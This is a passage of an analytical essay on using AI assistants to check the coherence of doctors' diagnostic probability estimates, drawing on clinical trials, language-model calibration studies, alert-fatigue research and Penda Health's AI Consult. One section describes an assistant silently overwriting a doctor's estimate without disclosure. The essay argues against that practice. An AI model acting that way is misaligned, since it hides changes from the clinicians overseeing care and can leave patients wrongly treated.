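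This assumption could cause appropriate testing to be counted as inappropriate. Suppose a patient's true pretest probability is 20%, and a negative scan has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. The post-test probability is 2.4%, and the testing counts as appropriate. If the doctor did not write down the 20%, the calculation starts from 85% and ends at 36%, and the same testing counts as inappropriate. Part of the program's apparent benefit may therefore come from better record-keeping.

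The effect on patients is also uncertain. After three months, 2 of 375 patients in the program's group and 6 of 589 in the other group had a definite clot, but the researchers had not designed the trial to detect such a difference. They also lost track of 27% of the patients in the program's group whose doctors had ruled out embolism, compared with 11% of such patients in the other group.

### Updating the doctor's own estimate

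*Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a trial planned at the University of California, San Francisco, that would compare substitution with a mixture of calculation and the AI's own evidence. The 100 participants would range from residents and nurse practitioners to senior doctors. Each would read eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness and estimate the probability of five diagnoses before and after seeing the AI's output.

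In half the trial's conditions, the clinician would see the AI's own probability for each diagnosis. *Integrating AI Predictions With Clinician Expertise*, Tundra Space's directory entry for the trial, describes the other half. The system would hide that probability and treat the AI's output like a test result, converting it into a likelihood ratio and applying it to the clinician's first estimate. In the entry's example, an assessment moves from 45% to 72%.

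That shift implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.1. If a second clinician had started at 10%, the same evidence would have raised the estimate only to 26%. This design gives weight to whatever each clinician noticed at the bedside, which a plain substitute discards. But it also preserves a bad starting estimate, as calculation does.

An assistant that updates the doctor's estimate could also count the same evidence twice. The directory's sample display for the AI's own probability lists pain spreading to the left arm among the reasons for suspecting a heart attack. A clinician would normally have considered that symptom when choosing 45%. If the likelihood ratio also reflects it, the updated figure will be too high. The assistant can avoid this only by leaving out of its ratio any evidence the doctor had already considered.

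Half of each clinician's cases would contain deliberately misleading predictions, which should show whether updating limits the damage from a bad AI. Some displays would also include a margin of uncertainty. The researchers planned to make this margin one and a half times as wide for the misleading predictions, a visible clue that real software may not provide when it is wrong.

The trial had not begun when its public records were last updated. Tundra Space's entry, updated on 9 March 2026, gives a start date of February 2026 and a completion date of December 2026 but lists the study as not yet recruiting. UCSF's page gives the same status.

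### Silent correction

In all these trials, clinicians saw the computed figure and were free to ignore it. An assistant could instead change the doctor's estimate without saying so. It might replace the doctor's 85% with 52.9% in the record, or leave 85% on the screen but base its treatment advice on 52.9%.

Silent correction is attractive because it takes none of the doctor's time and provokes no argument. Researchers who combine forecasts already adjust people's estimates without asking them. But these researchers use the final number themselves and know how they produced it, whereas silent correction in a hospital hides the adjustment from the doctor who has to act on the number.

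The doctor cannot dispute a change that the assistant has not shown. If the doctor had found a swollen calf, as in the earlier example, 85% was correct, and seeing the correction would give the doctor a reason to mention the finding. If the assistant changed the estimate silently, nobody would know there was anything to discuss, and the patient might go untreated.

The error can then spread. A colleague who reads 52.9% in the notes will take it for the judgement of someone who examined the patient. If that colleague's assistant uses the figure as a new pretest probability, it may apply the positive result a second time and arrive at about 83%. The doctor who made the mistake learns nothing from it and will probably misread the next test in the same way.

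An assistant can show its correction in one sentence, such as "Starting from your 20%, this result gives about 53%, not 85%, unless something else has changed." The record should keep the doctor's figure beside the assistant's, with the inputs and method used to calculate the new one. The doctor can then reject the 20%, the test's published accuracy or the correction itself. An assistant can reasonably make changes without telling the doctor only when they are too small to matter, such as adjusting a list of rounded percentages so that it adds up to 100% instead of 101%.

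## Whether the assistant's own probabilities are better

The assistant can flag incoherent estimates using only the doctor's own numbers and some arithmetic, but it should replace the 85% with its own figure only if it can judge this patient more accurately than the doctor. If the assistant is usually wrong by 20 percentage points and the doctor by 10, substitution makes care worse, however incoherent the doctor's estimates are. The case for substitution therefore depends on how coherent and accurate language models' probabilities are, and on what happens when a doctor and a model work together.

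### Coherence in language models

Under the law of total probability, the chance of an outcome is the average of its chances under each possible explanation, weighted by how likely each explanation is. Suppose a breathless patient has a 30% chance of an embolism, and the chance of needing intensive care is 20% with an embolism and 5% without one. The overall chance of needing intensive care is then 30% of 20% plus 70% of 5%, or 9.5%. A model that gives the first three figures but estimates the overall chance at 15% when asked for it directly is incoherent.

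*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models for this kind of conflict. Each question came with a short set of records, such as the past accuracy of several news sources or an inspection log for a faulty pump. The model had to infer something the records did not state, such as which fault the pump had. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the chance of an outcome, the chance of each explanation, and the chance of the outcome under each explanation. He then compared the model's direct estimate of the outcome with the one implied by its other answers. Every question had an exact correct answer, so he could also measure accuracy.

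The two answers differed by 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and faster model, had the largest gaps. When the simpler problems stated every number, all seven models were almost exactly coherent. The gaps were larger when the records used words such as "usually", as medical notes do, or when a claim had several linked parts.

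Some of the gaps came from the wording of the question. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate this noise from incoherence that persisted in all three. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but most of GLM's was noise, which averaging several answers would reduce. Gemini's answers also varied with the wording, but the conflict between its probabilities remained. Potash detected persistent incoherence in Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol, though it was very small in GPT-6.1 Sol.

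Within every model, larger gaps between its two answers went with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this link follows from arithmetic, as it does for a doctor's conflicting estimates, and a gap does not show which answer to trust. When the two answers were far apart, the one built from parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

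Even the most coherent model was often inaccurate. On Potash's log-odds scale, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were about four times as far from the truth as from the probabilities implied by its own component estimates. For an estimate near 50%, the gap from the truth is about 8 percentage points. Some of this error reflects how a model translates words like "usually" into numbers. None of the questions was clinical, and newer models have come out since.

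*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested slightly older models on other rules. In English, three of five models never broke the conjunction rule, and the other two broke it 5% and 10% of the time. In the survey by Arkes and colleagues, 78% of specialists broke it. The two studies used different questions, but the difference in error rates is so large that models are probably much better than specialists at following this rule.

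The same five models did worse on graded questions, where the evidence for an outcome gets steadily stronger and the estimate should move in one direction. Their estimates moved the wrong way in 27.8% to 33.3% of the English comparisons, and one model's did so in 47% of the Japanese ones. In medicine, a model might be asked about the same breathless patient at four successively lower oxygen levels and put the chance of an embolism at 20%, 30%, 27% and 40%. The estimate falls at the third level even though the patient is sicker. With a treatment threshold of 28%, the estimates would support treating the patient at the second level but not at the third.

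A clinical experiment found far fewer reversals. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, changed the breathing measurements in real intensive-care records and asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, for the risk that the patient would need a ventilator. The estimate rose with each increase in severity in 99.9% of cases. But the three levels of worsening raised it by an average of 16, 31 and 45 percentage points, and small inconsistencies could hardly reverse differences that large.

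Cho and Koshiyama also asked 16 models for the chance that a plan would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%, but the models' average totals ranged from 92.3% to 116.6%. Cho and Koshiyama call a total above 100% optimism. However, overrating failure would raise the total as much as overrating success, so the result is weak evidence of optimism, though it is good evidence of incoherence. When the question stated the probability, every model repeated it correctly and the discrepancy disappeared.

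A model's coherence also depends on how software extracts its probabilities. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not. When they read the probabilities from the model's first word of output, the sum of each pair differed from 100% by an average of 29 percentage points. When the model wrote its probabilities out, the average difference was 12 points. A designer could therefore more than halve the model's incoherence by changing only the extraction method.

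### Accuracy on clinical questions

An early comparison, *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023), ran GPT-4 100 times on each scenario that Morgan and colleagues had given to 553 practitioners. GPT-4's average error was smaller than the practitioners' before the test in all four clinical scenarios and after a negative result in all five scenarios, partly because its answers varied less. After a positive result, it did better in two scenarios, about the same in two and worse in one.

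GPT-4's two median answers for each test also imply a likelihood ratio, which measures how much the result changed its estimate. The table lists this ratio next to the practitioners' ratio and the published one.

| Positive test | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after | GPT-4's implied ratio | Practitioners' implied ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray for pneumonia | 72% | 95% | 7.4 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
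| Mammogram for breast cancer | 1% | 8% | 8.6 | 44.3 | 13–33 |
| Exercise stress test for heart disease | 3% | 69% | 72 | 21.0 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Urine culture for infection | 26% | 90% | 26 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The mammogram ratio is rough because rounding has a large effect at 1%. The stress test is the clearest case. GPT-4's starting estimate of 3% was within the evidence range of 1% to 4%, while the practitioners' 10% was too high. But GPT-4 overrated the positive result even more than they did, and its estimate of 69% was far above the 2% to 11% that the evidence supported. After a negative result, which should have lowered the estimate, its median rose to 5%.

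Calculating the update would have corrected the first of these errors. Applying the published likelihood ratio to GPT-4's pretest estimate of 3% gives between 6% and 8%, within the evidence range. An assistant could therefore use a model for the pretest estimate and ordinary software for the update. This would not have helped with the urine culture, where GPT-4 started at 26% and the evidence supported 1% at most. The scenario presented the patient as having a urinary tract infection. Some practitioners, but not GPT-4, noticed that the patient had only harmless bacteria.

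GPT-4 is now several generations old. Stanford Medicine (2026) reports that in several 2025 studies, language models matched or outperformed physicians at diagnosis and treatment planning on fixed written cases. But an assistant that replaces a doctor's estimates with its own needs to give each possible diagnosis the right probability, which is a different skill from naming the right diagnosis.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, on 29 cases presented in stages. The models did best at the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, where several of the researchers work, says that every model got it right more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. The models did worst at the differential diagnosis, the early list of conditions that could explain the symptoms,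 where failure rates often exceeded 80%.

The scoring makes that figure look worse than it is. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 90% of the time would get the whole list right only 35% of the time. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off. Still, the weakness appears while several diagnoses remain possible, which is when doctors' estimates are most likely to need checking.

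Rao and colleagues scored lists, not probabilities. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, diagnoses given a 70% chance are right 70% of the time. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration on 172 exam questions and on 52 difficult cases, each with a list of possible diagnoses that included the right one. It compared GPT-6 Sol with several "decision models", a new kind of model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The table compares the average probability that four of the models gave to their chosen answers with how often those answers were right.

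| Model | Exam questions in English: stated | Exam questions in English: correct | Cases: stated | Cases: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 98.8% | 99.4% | 81.4% | 76.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.4% | 97.7% | 70.3% | 63.5% |
| Jev 1.13 | 91.9% | 91.9% | 65.9% | 50.0% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 93.4% | 86.0% | 73.0% | 40.4% |

GPT-6 Sol was close to calibrated on both tasks. It gave 23 of its answers on the cases a probability of at least 90%, and all 23 were right. Jev was perfectly calibrated on average on the exam questions but overconfident by 16 percentage points on the cases, so a model that is well calibrated on one task may not be on another, even within one specialty. There were only 52 cases, so GPT-6 Sol's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 86%. Most of the cases were also published reports that might have been in the models' training data.

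In another 18 cases, the list did not include the correct diagnosis. When the researchers added "None of the above", GPT-6 Sol never chose it. Redelmeier and colleagues found that doctors also underrate possibilities nobody has named, so a model and a doctor can make the same mistake. An assistant that only redistributes probabilities over the doctor's list will not find the true diagnosis if the list omits it.

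Predicting what will happen to a real patient is harder still. In the intensive-care study by Zeng and Zhang, Qwen3-8B was barely better than chance at predicting which patients would soon need a ventilator. All eight models in the study were much smaller than the leading ones, so the results are a reason for caution about the cheap models a hospital might run on its own computers.

### Doctor and model together

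Even a model that is more accurate than doctors may not make them more accurate. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The researchers had carefully developed the instructions for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own, so the comparison partly measures skill at using the software.

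Later reviews find that AI usually helps clinicians, but that a clinician and an AI together seldom do better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across 52 clinical studies. Clinicians benefited more when they saw the AI's output together with the case than when they saw it afterwards. An assistant that checks a doctor's estimates may therefore produce the smaller benefit, because the doctor must give the estimates before the assistant can check them.

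Two meta-analyses from 2026 focus on language models. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues' *AI Consilium* (2026), they show that clinicians with a model do better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures, although the size of the benefit varies and the risk of bias is substantial. The evidence is also limited, as one of the two, Wang and Zhang's *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026), could combine results on diagnostic accuracy from only two of its ten peer-reviewed studies.

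The result also depends on whether the person or the AI is better to begin with. Epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which working with AI improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. Similarly, the report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which the AI outperformed 78% of them at reading chest X-rays, but showing them its output did not improve their accuracy on average. The AI's advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was unsure.

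The best argument for combining the doctor's estimates with the model's is that their errors differ. Suppose the doctor's estimates are typically off by 20 percentage points and the model's by 15. If their errors are unrelated, the average is typically off by only 12.5 points, better than either alone. If they always err in the same direction and in proportion, the average is off by 17.5 points, and the model alone would be better. Analytica World's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of written cases in which groups of people and models did best because the two made different errors. In the stress test case, however, the practitioners' median after a positive result was 70% and GPT-4's was 69%, so averaging them would not have helped.

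Averaging the two figures also differs from showing a doctor the model's figure, which the doctor may ignore or adopt outright. The trials therefore support offering the assistant's estimate as a second opinion more than using it to replace the doctor's own.

### Checks before questioning a doctor

An assistant should ask itself the question in several ways before it offers its own figure. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a study of how models use clinical evidence, tested the stability of diagnostic probabilities by repeating the request, rewording it, reordering the possible diagnoses and changing which ones were on the list. An assistant can do the same, and can also ask for the chance that the patient does not have an embolism. If its answers range from 48% to 55% and the treatment threshold is 60%, they all support the same decision. If they range from 46% to 66%, some support treatment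 and others don't, so the assistant should not tell the doctor that 85% should be a different number.

The assistant should then compare its direct estimate with one calculated from its components. For the embolism patient, it can estimate the post-test probability directly and also calculate it from its own pretest estimate and the test's published accuracy. The designers can establish in advance which figure is usually better for their model, as Potash did, but they would need to repeat the comparison on clinical cases and whenever they changed the model. Until they have done so, the assistant should offer neither figure when the two are far apart.

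The assistant should also form its estimate before it sees the doctor's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, reading the doctor's diagnoses made the AI far more likely to list the same ones. Zeng and Zhang measured a similar effect on probabilities. They gave Qwen3-8B the same patient data and told it that its own previous estimate had been either 10% or 90%. The higher figure raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points. Instructing the model to consider the evidence first, or warning it that the earlier estimate might be wrong, reduced the effect only slightly and did not make its estimates more accurate.

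The software therefore has to withhold the earlier figure from the model, since telling the model to disregard it is not enough. This is easy if the doctor typed 85% into a form, but harder if the doctor wrote "almost certainly a clot" in the notes, which may also record the swollen calf that justifies the estimate. One solution is to extract the findings first, pass them to a fresh session without the doctor's conclusions, and compare its estimate with the doctor's only at the end. That session should also exclude the assistant's own earlier estimates. When Zeng and Zhang gave Qwen3-8B its previous assessment of a patient, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%.

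A model can pass all these checks and still be wrong, because they test only whether its answers agree with one another. GPT-4 might have given much the same high estimate for the urine infection however the question was worded. Such an error can be detected only by comparing the model's probabilities with what happened to patients, preferably patients with the same condition at the hospital that will use the model. If nobody has made that comparison, the assistant should flag the conflict without offering a figure of its own.

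## Whether doctors act on warnings

A flag helps the patient only if the doctor reads it and reconsiders. For decades, prescribing software has alerted doctors to dangerous drug interactions and patients' allergies, but doctors have dismissed most of these alerts and carried on with the prescription.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an average override rate of 79.8% for drug-interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 articles and put the rate at 90%. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, cited in *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information*, found that clinicians overrode between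 49% and 96% of alerts.

Overriding a warning can be the right decision. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports a review of 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who most often overrode drug-interaction alerts at a group of Harvard-affiliated practices. Reviewers judged 68.2% appropriate, even though the practices had already tried to screen out unimportant alerts. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. Doctors will also have good and bad reasons for dismissing incoherence flags. A doctor who moved from 20% to 85% is right to dismiss the flag if the reason was a swollen calf, but not if the doctor misread the test.

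### Why doctors stop paying attention

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings as their number, or the share that are irrelevant, rises. One proposed explanation is that each alert takes time and thought, so a doctor who receives too many can no longer pick out the important ones. The other is that doctors who have seen many irrelevant alerts learn to expect the next one to be irrelevant too. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians also miss the ones that could prevent harm. Showing fewer alerts would reduce overload, but doctors who have learned to distrust alerts will start reading them again only if a larger share are useful.

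*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 1,000 drug alerts. Clinicians accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug alerts.

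Clinicians who received more reminders per visit were less likely to accept them, but those with more visits a year were not. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (for example, 14% instead of 20%). About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and the acceptance rate was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode later copies 88% of the time.

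These results fit both mechanisms, because repeated reminders add to the load and seldom contain anything new. Ancker and colleagues found little support for another idea, that clinicians tire of any alert once it is familiar. Only one of six newly introduced reminders lost its effect after an early peak. It was for flu vaccination, and patients who came in later had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But six is a small sample, and the researchers cite an earlier study in which the response to one alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They also compared clinicians with one another, so their figures do not prove that cutting reminders would raise acceptance. When a children's hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell only from 93% to 86%.

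### How useful flags get lost

Incoherence flags could go the same way, because some will come from misread notes and many correct ones will make no difference to treatment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant checks 1,000 sets of estimates in a month and 200 of them are incoherent. The treatment threshold lies between the doctor's figure and the coherent one in only 40 of those 200. The assistant flags 90% of the incoherent sets and wrongly flags 10% of the 800 coherent ones. It therefore raises 180 correct flags and 80 false ones, and only 36 of the 260 (90% of the 40) could improve a patient's treatment.

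The designers could try to make the assistant better at reading notes, so that it wrongly flags only 5% of the coherent sets. Or they could leave its reading unchanged and show a flag only if the threshold lies between the two figures. If this is true of a fifth of the false flags, 16 remain.

| Design | Flags a month | Flags that could improve treatment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every conflict | 260 | 36 | 14% |
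| Flag every conflict, with half as many misreadings | 220 | 36 | 16% |
| Flag only conflicts that could change treatment | 52 | 36 | 69% |

Halving the misreadings hardly helps, because most of the useless flags correctly identify conflicts that are harmless. Not flagging harmless conflicts removes four-fifths of the flags without losing any useful ones.

The share of flags that are useful may also affect how many of the useful ones doctors act on. Ancker and colleagues suggest that the share of alerts clinicians respond to may roughly match the share that are useful, which psychologists call probability matching. If doctors did this and could not tell at a glance which flags were useful, they would act on about 5 of the 36 useful flags under the first design and about 25 under the third. Doctors can probably recognize some of the useful flags, so the actual difference would be smaller.

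### What alerts do for patients

In a 2020 meta-analysis by Kwan and colleagues that covered about 1.2 million patients, most decision support systems produced small to moderate improvements in the care they targeted (summarised in Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*). In an editorial on the meta-analysis, Sarkar points out that patients' outcomes did not improve significantly in the 30 trials that measured them, and calls the performance of current systems disappointing.

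One reason may be that clinicians often don't use the systems. In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) reviewed two decades of research and found an average uptake of 34.2%, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. Only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies had reported uptake at all. Uptake was higher where the developers had formally checked that the patient data behind the advice were available and of good quality. An incoherence checker that relies on old or copied notes would not pass such a check.

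Some alerts may do harm. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (2021) reports a trial in which F. Perry Wilson and colleagues randomly assigned 6,030 patients with a sudden loss of kidney function to usual care or to an electronic alert for their clinicians. In the alert group, 21.3% of patients got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those given usual care, so the alerts had no detectable benefit overall. But in the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those without alerts, according to Physician's Weekly.

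Those two hospitals had only 765 of the patients, and results from a small part of a trial are often misleading. Wilson could not explain the deaths, but in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), he wondered whether clinicians had given too much intravenous fluid or become distracted. Later evidence is less alarming. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with a total of 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with lower mortality, but where they were used, kidney injuries progressed less often and more patients received dialysis.

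Making alerts harder to dismiss can lead doctors to follow them more often, but it can also delay treatment. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010), Strom and colleagues tested an alert that all but blocked orders combining the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed necessary treatment for four patients.

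A block would suit incoherence flags even less. A doctor who could not prescribe until the estimates agreed could raise the pretest estimate, and the record would then contain a number the doctor had made up to satisfy the software.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Most of the studies so far tested alerts based on fixed rules. Two large studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, tested a language model. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check the record for mistakes during each visit.

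*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda designed its decision support tool. An earlier version gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically and showed its result in one of three colours. A green tick meant no concerns. A yellow bell meant a moderate concern, which the clinician could open or ignore. A red pop-up meant a serious problem, and the clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing but could leave the decision unchanged.

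Penda first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda decided to run the check each time the clinician finished an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis. Penda also had to make the red alerts less sensitive, because gaps in the patient's history triggered them too often in early versions.

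Even so, clinicians ignored many red alerts at first. AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians without access to it, so the researchers could see which visits would have ended with an unresolved red alert. At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups; showing the alerts therefore made almost no difference. Penda then made the tool more reliable and began "active deployment", in which respected colleagues coached clinicians in using it and each clinician learned how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

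The study covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. During the first month, before active deployment, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could easily be chance. The clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of their visits in which any part of the record came back red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%.

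Visits were longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their ratings also depended on what clinicians wrote down, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

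*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that tested whether patients benefited. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription.

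Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted result probably points the other way from the raw percentages because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, the AI group had 329 patients and the other group had 24. The confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

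The clinicians' records did improve. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were each about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. This agrees with the earlier study. The two studies differ mainly in what they measured, and better decisions in the records do not always produce a visible difference in patients two weeks later, especially when about 98% of them do well anyway. The comparison group may also have been better than usual, because the trial began four days after the earlier study ended and some clinicians now working without the tool may already have learned from it.

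The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how clinicians responded to them.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Share | Clinician's response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 49.4% | Followed fully | 19.5% |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 42.4% | Followed partly | 57.3% |
| Neutral | 4.0% | Did not follow | 23.2% |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% | | |

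The panel considered the clinician's choice to follow or not follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases, far more than the 23.2% in which the clinician did not follow it at all. At least half of the partial responses must have been judged unjustified, even if every refusal and every case of full compliance was too. Counting partial responses as successes would therefore make the alerts look more effective than they were.

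Still, clinicians at least partly followed 76.8% of the red alerts, whereas clinicians in other studies overrode about 80% of drug-interaction alerts. The alerts were mostly good, and the software showed pop-ups only for serious problems. However, Penda's users were clinical officers, not doctors. In the New York study by Ancker and colleagues, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, so doctors might have overridden more of Penda's alerts.

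### When and how to show an incoherence flag

None of these trials tested a warning that a doctor's probability estimates conflict. Applying their findings to such warnings is extrapolation, though several of the studies had similar findings.

The assistant should show a flag only when the doctor is making a decision that the conflict could change. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* explained that clinicians dismiss a resuscitation alert that appears when they open a patient's chart because they have opened it with a specific goal, and "updating the resuscitation right then is not a priority". In the embolism case, a good time to show the flag is when the doctor enters 85% or begins to order treatment. Changing course is harder once the doctor has explained the treatment to the patient.

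Most flags should be passive, like Penda's yellow bell. A small mark beside the 85% would let the doctor open the explanation or carry on. A pop-up is justified when the doctor is about to do something harmful and hard to reverse, as in the birth case, where waiting for a vaginal delivery could injure the baby. Even then, the doctor should be able to close it and proceed.

The green tick is the one part of Penda's display that an incoherence checker should not copy. A doctor could easily think it meant the estimates were right, when it would mean only that they were consistent. Even AI Consult, which checked for errors of every kind, often gave false reassurance. The physicians still found a treatment error in about a third of the visits that ended with a green result for treatment.

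A single mistaken pretest estimate can conflict with the doctor's estimates after a blood test, a scan and a second scan. The assistant should group these conflicts into one flag that identifies the number they share, because acceptance fell with each extra reminder per visit in the New York study. If the doctor dismisses the flag, the assistant should not show it again for that patient unless a new estimate or decision makes the conflict relevant again.

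To measure whether the flags work, hospitals should count changed decisions and compare them with cases in which the software detects a conflict but shows nothing, as Penda did. Suppose doctors change the treatment in 30 of 100 cases with a flag and in 18 of 100 similar cases without one, perhaps because a colleague objected or another result arrived. The flags then account for only 12 of the 30 changes, and independent reviewers should check whether those changes were good. The override rate is a poor measure because some overrides are correct. Counting revised estimates is no better, since a doctor can revise the wrong number and change nothing for the patient.

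The hospital should repeat the measurement over time. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to measure alert fatigue. They propose measuring it as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established starting level, after allowing for other causes. If doctors respond appropriately to 60% of flags in the first three months and to 35% a year later, although the flags are as accurate as before, the assistant is probably showing too many.

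## Whether doctors follow the assistant when it is wrong

Doctors dismiss most drug-interaction alerts, but they sometimes accept advice they should have rejected. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is a bigger danger when the assistant corrects an estimate than when it asks a question. If the assistant asks what changed, a doctor can mention finding a swollen calf and keep a correct estimate of 85%. If it offers 52.9% instead, a doctor who trusts it too much may accept that figure.

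### Measuring reliance

A doctor who knows that an assistant is usually right, and has no time to check everything, is sensible to follow it most of the time, so following advice is not in itself a bias. Appropriate reliance means taking the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so researchers have to measure how often doctors do each.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced two measures for this purpose. Researchers record each person's answer before and after showing them the AI's. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%.

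Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree in 50 cases, and the AI is right in 40 of them and the doctor in 10. A doctor who always defers to the AI scores 100% on AI reliance (switching when the AI is right) and 0% on self-reliance (holding firm when the AI is wrong). A more careful doctor who switches in 30 of the 40 cases and holds firm in 8 of the 10 scores 75% and 80%. The careful doctor gets 38 cases right and the one who always defers gets 40, so the doctor who always defers would look better in a study that measured only accuracy. But if the hospital begins to treat patients whom the AI handles badly, and the AI is right in only 10 of the 50 disagreements, the doctor who always defers gets 10 right, while the careful doctor, switching and holding firm at the same rates as before, gets about 40.

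*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance, describes these measures as one of three main approaches and notes that little research has tested whether the approaches are valid across different fields. The measures also require a right answer, which a probability for a single patient does not have. Researchers could instead use written cases with a known true probability and count a decision as right if it falls on the correct side of the treatment threshold. If the threshold is 60%, a doctor who moves from 85% to 65% after seeing the assistant's 52.9% has gone more than halfway towards the advice but still treats the patient.

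### What wrong advice does to doctors' answers

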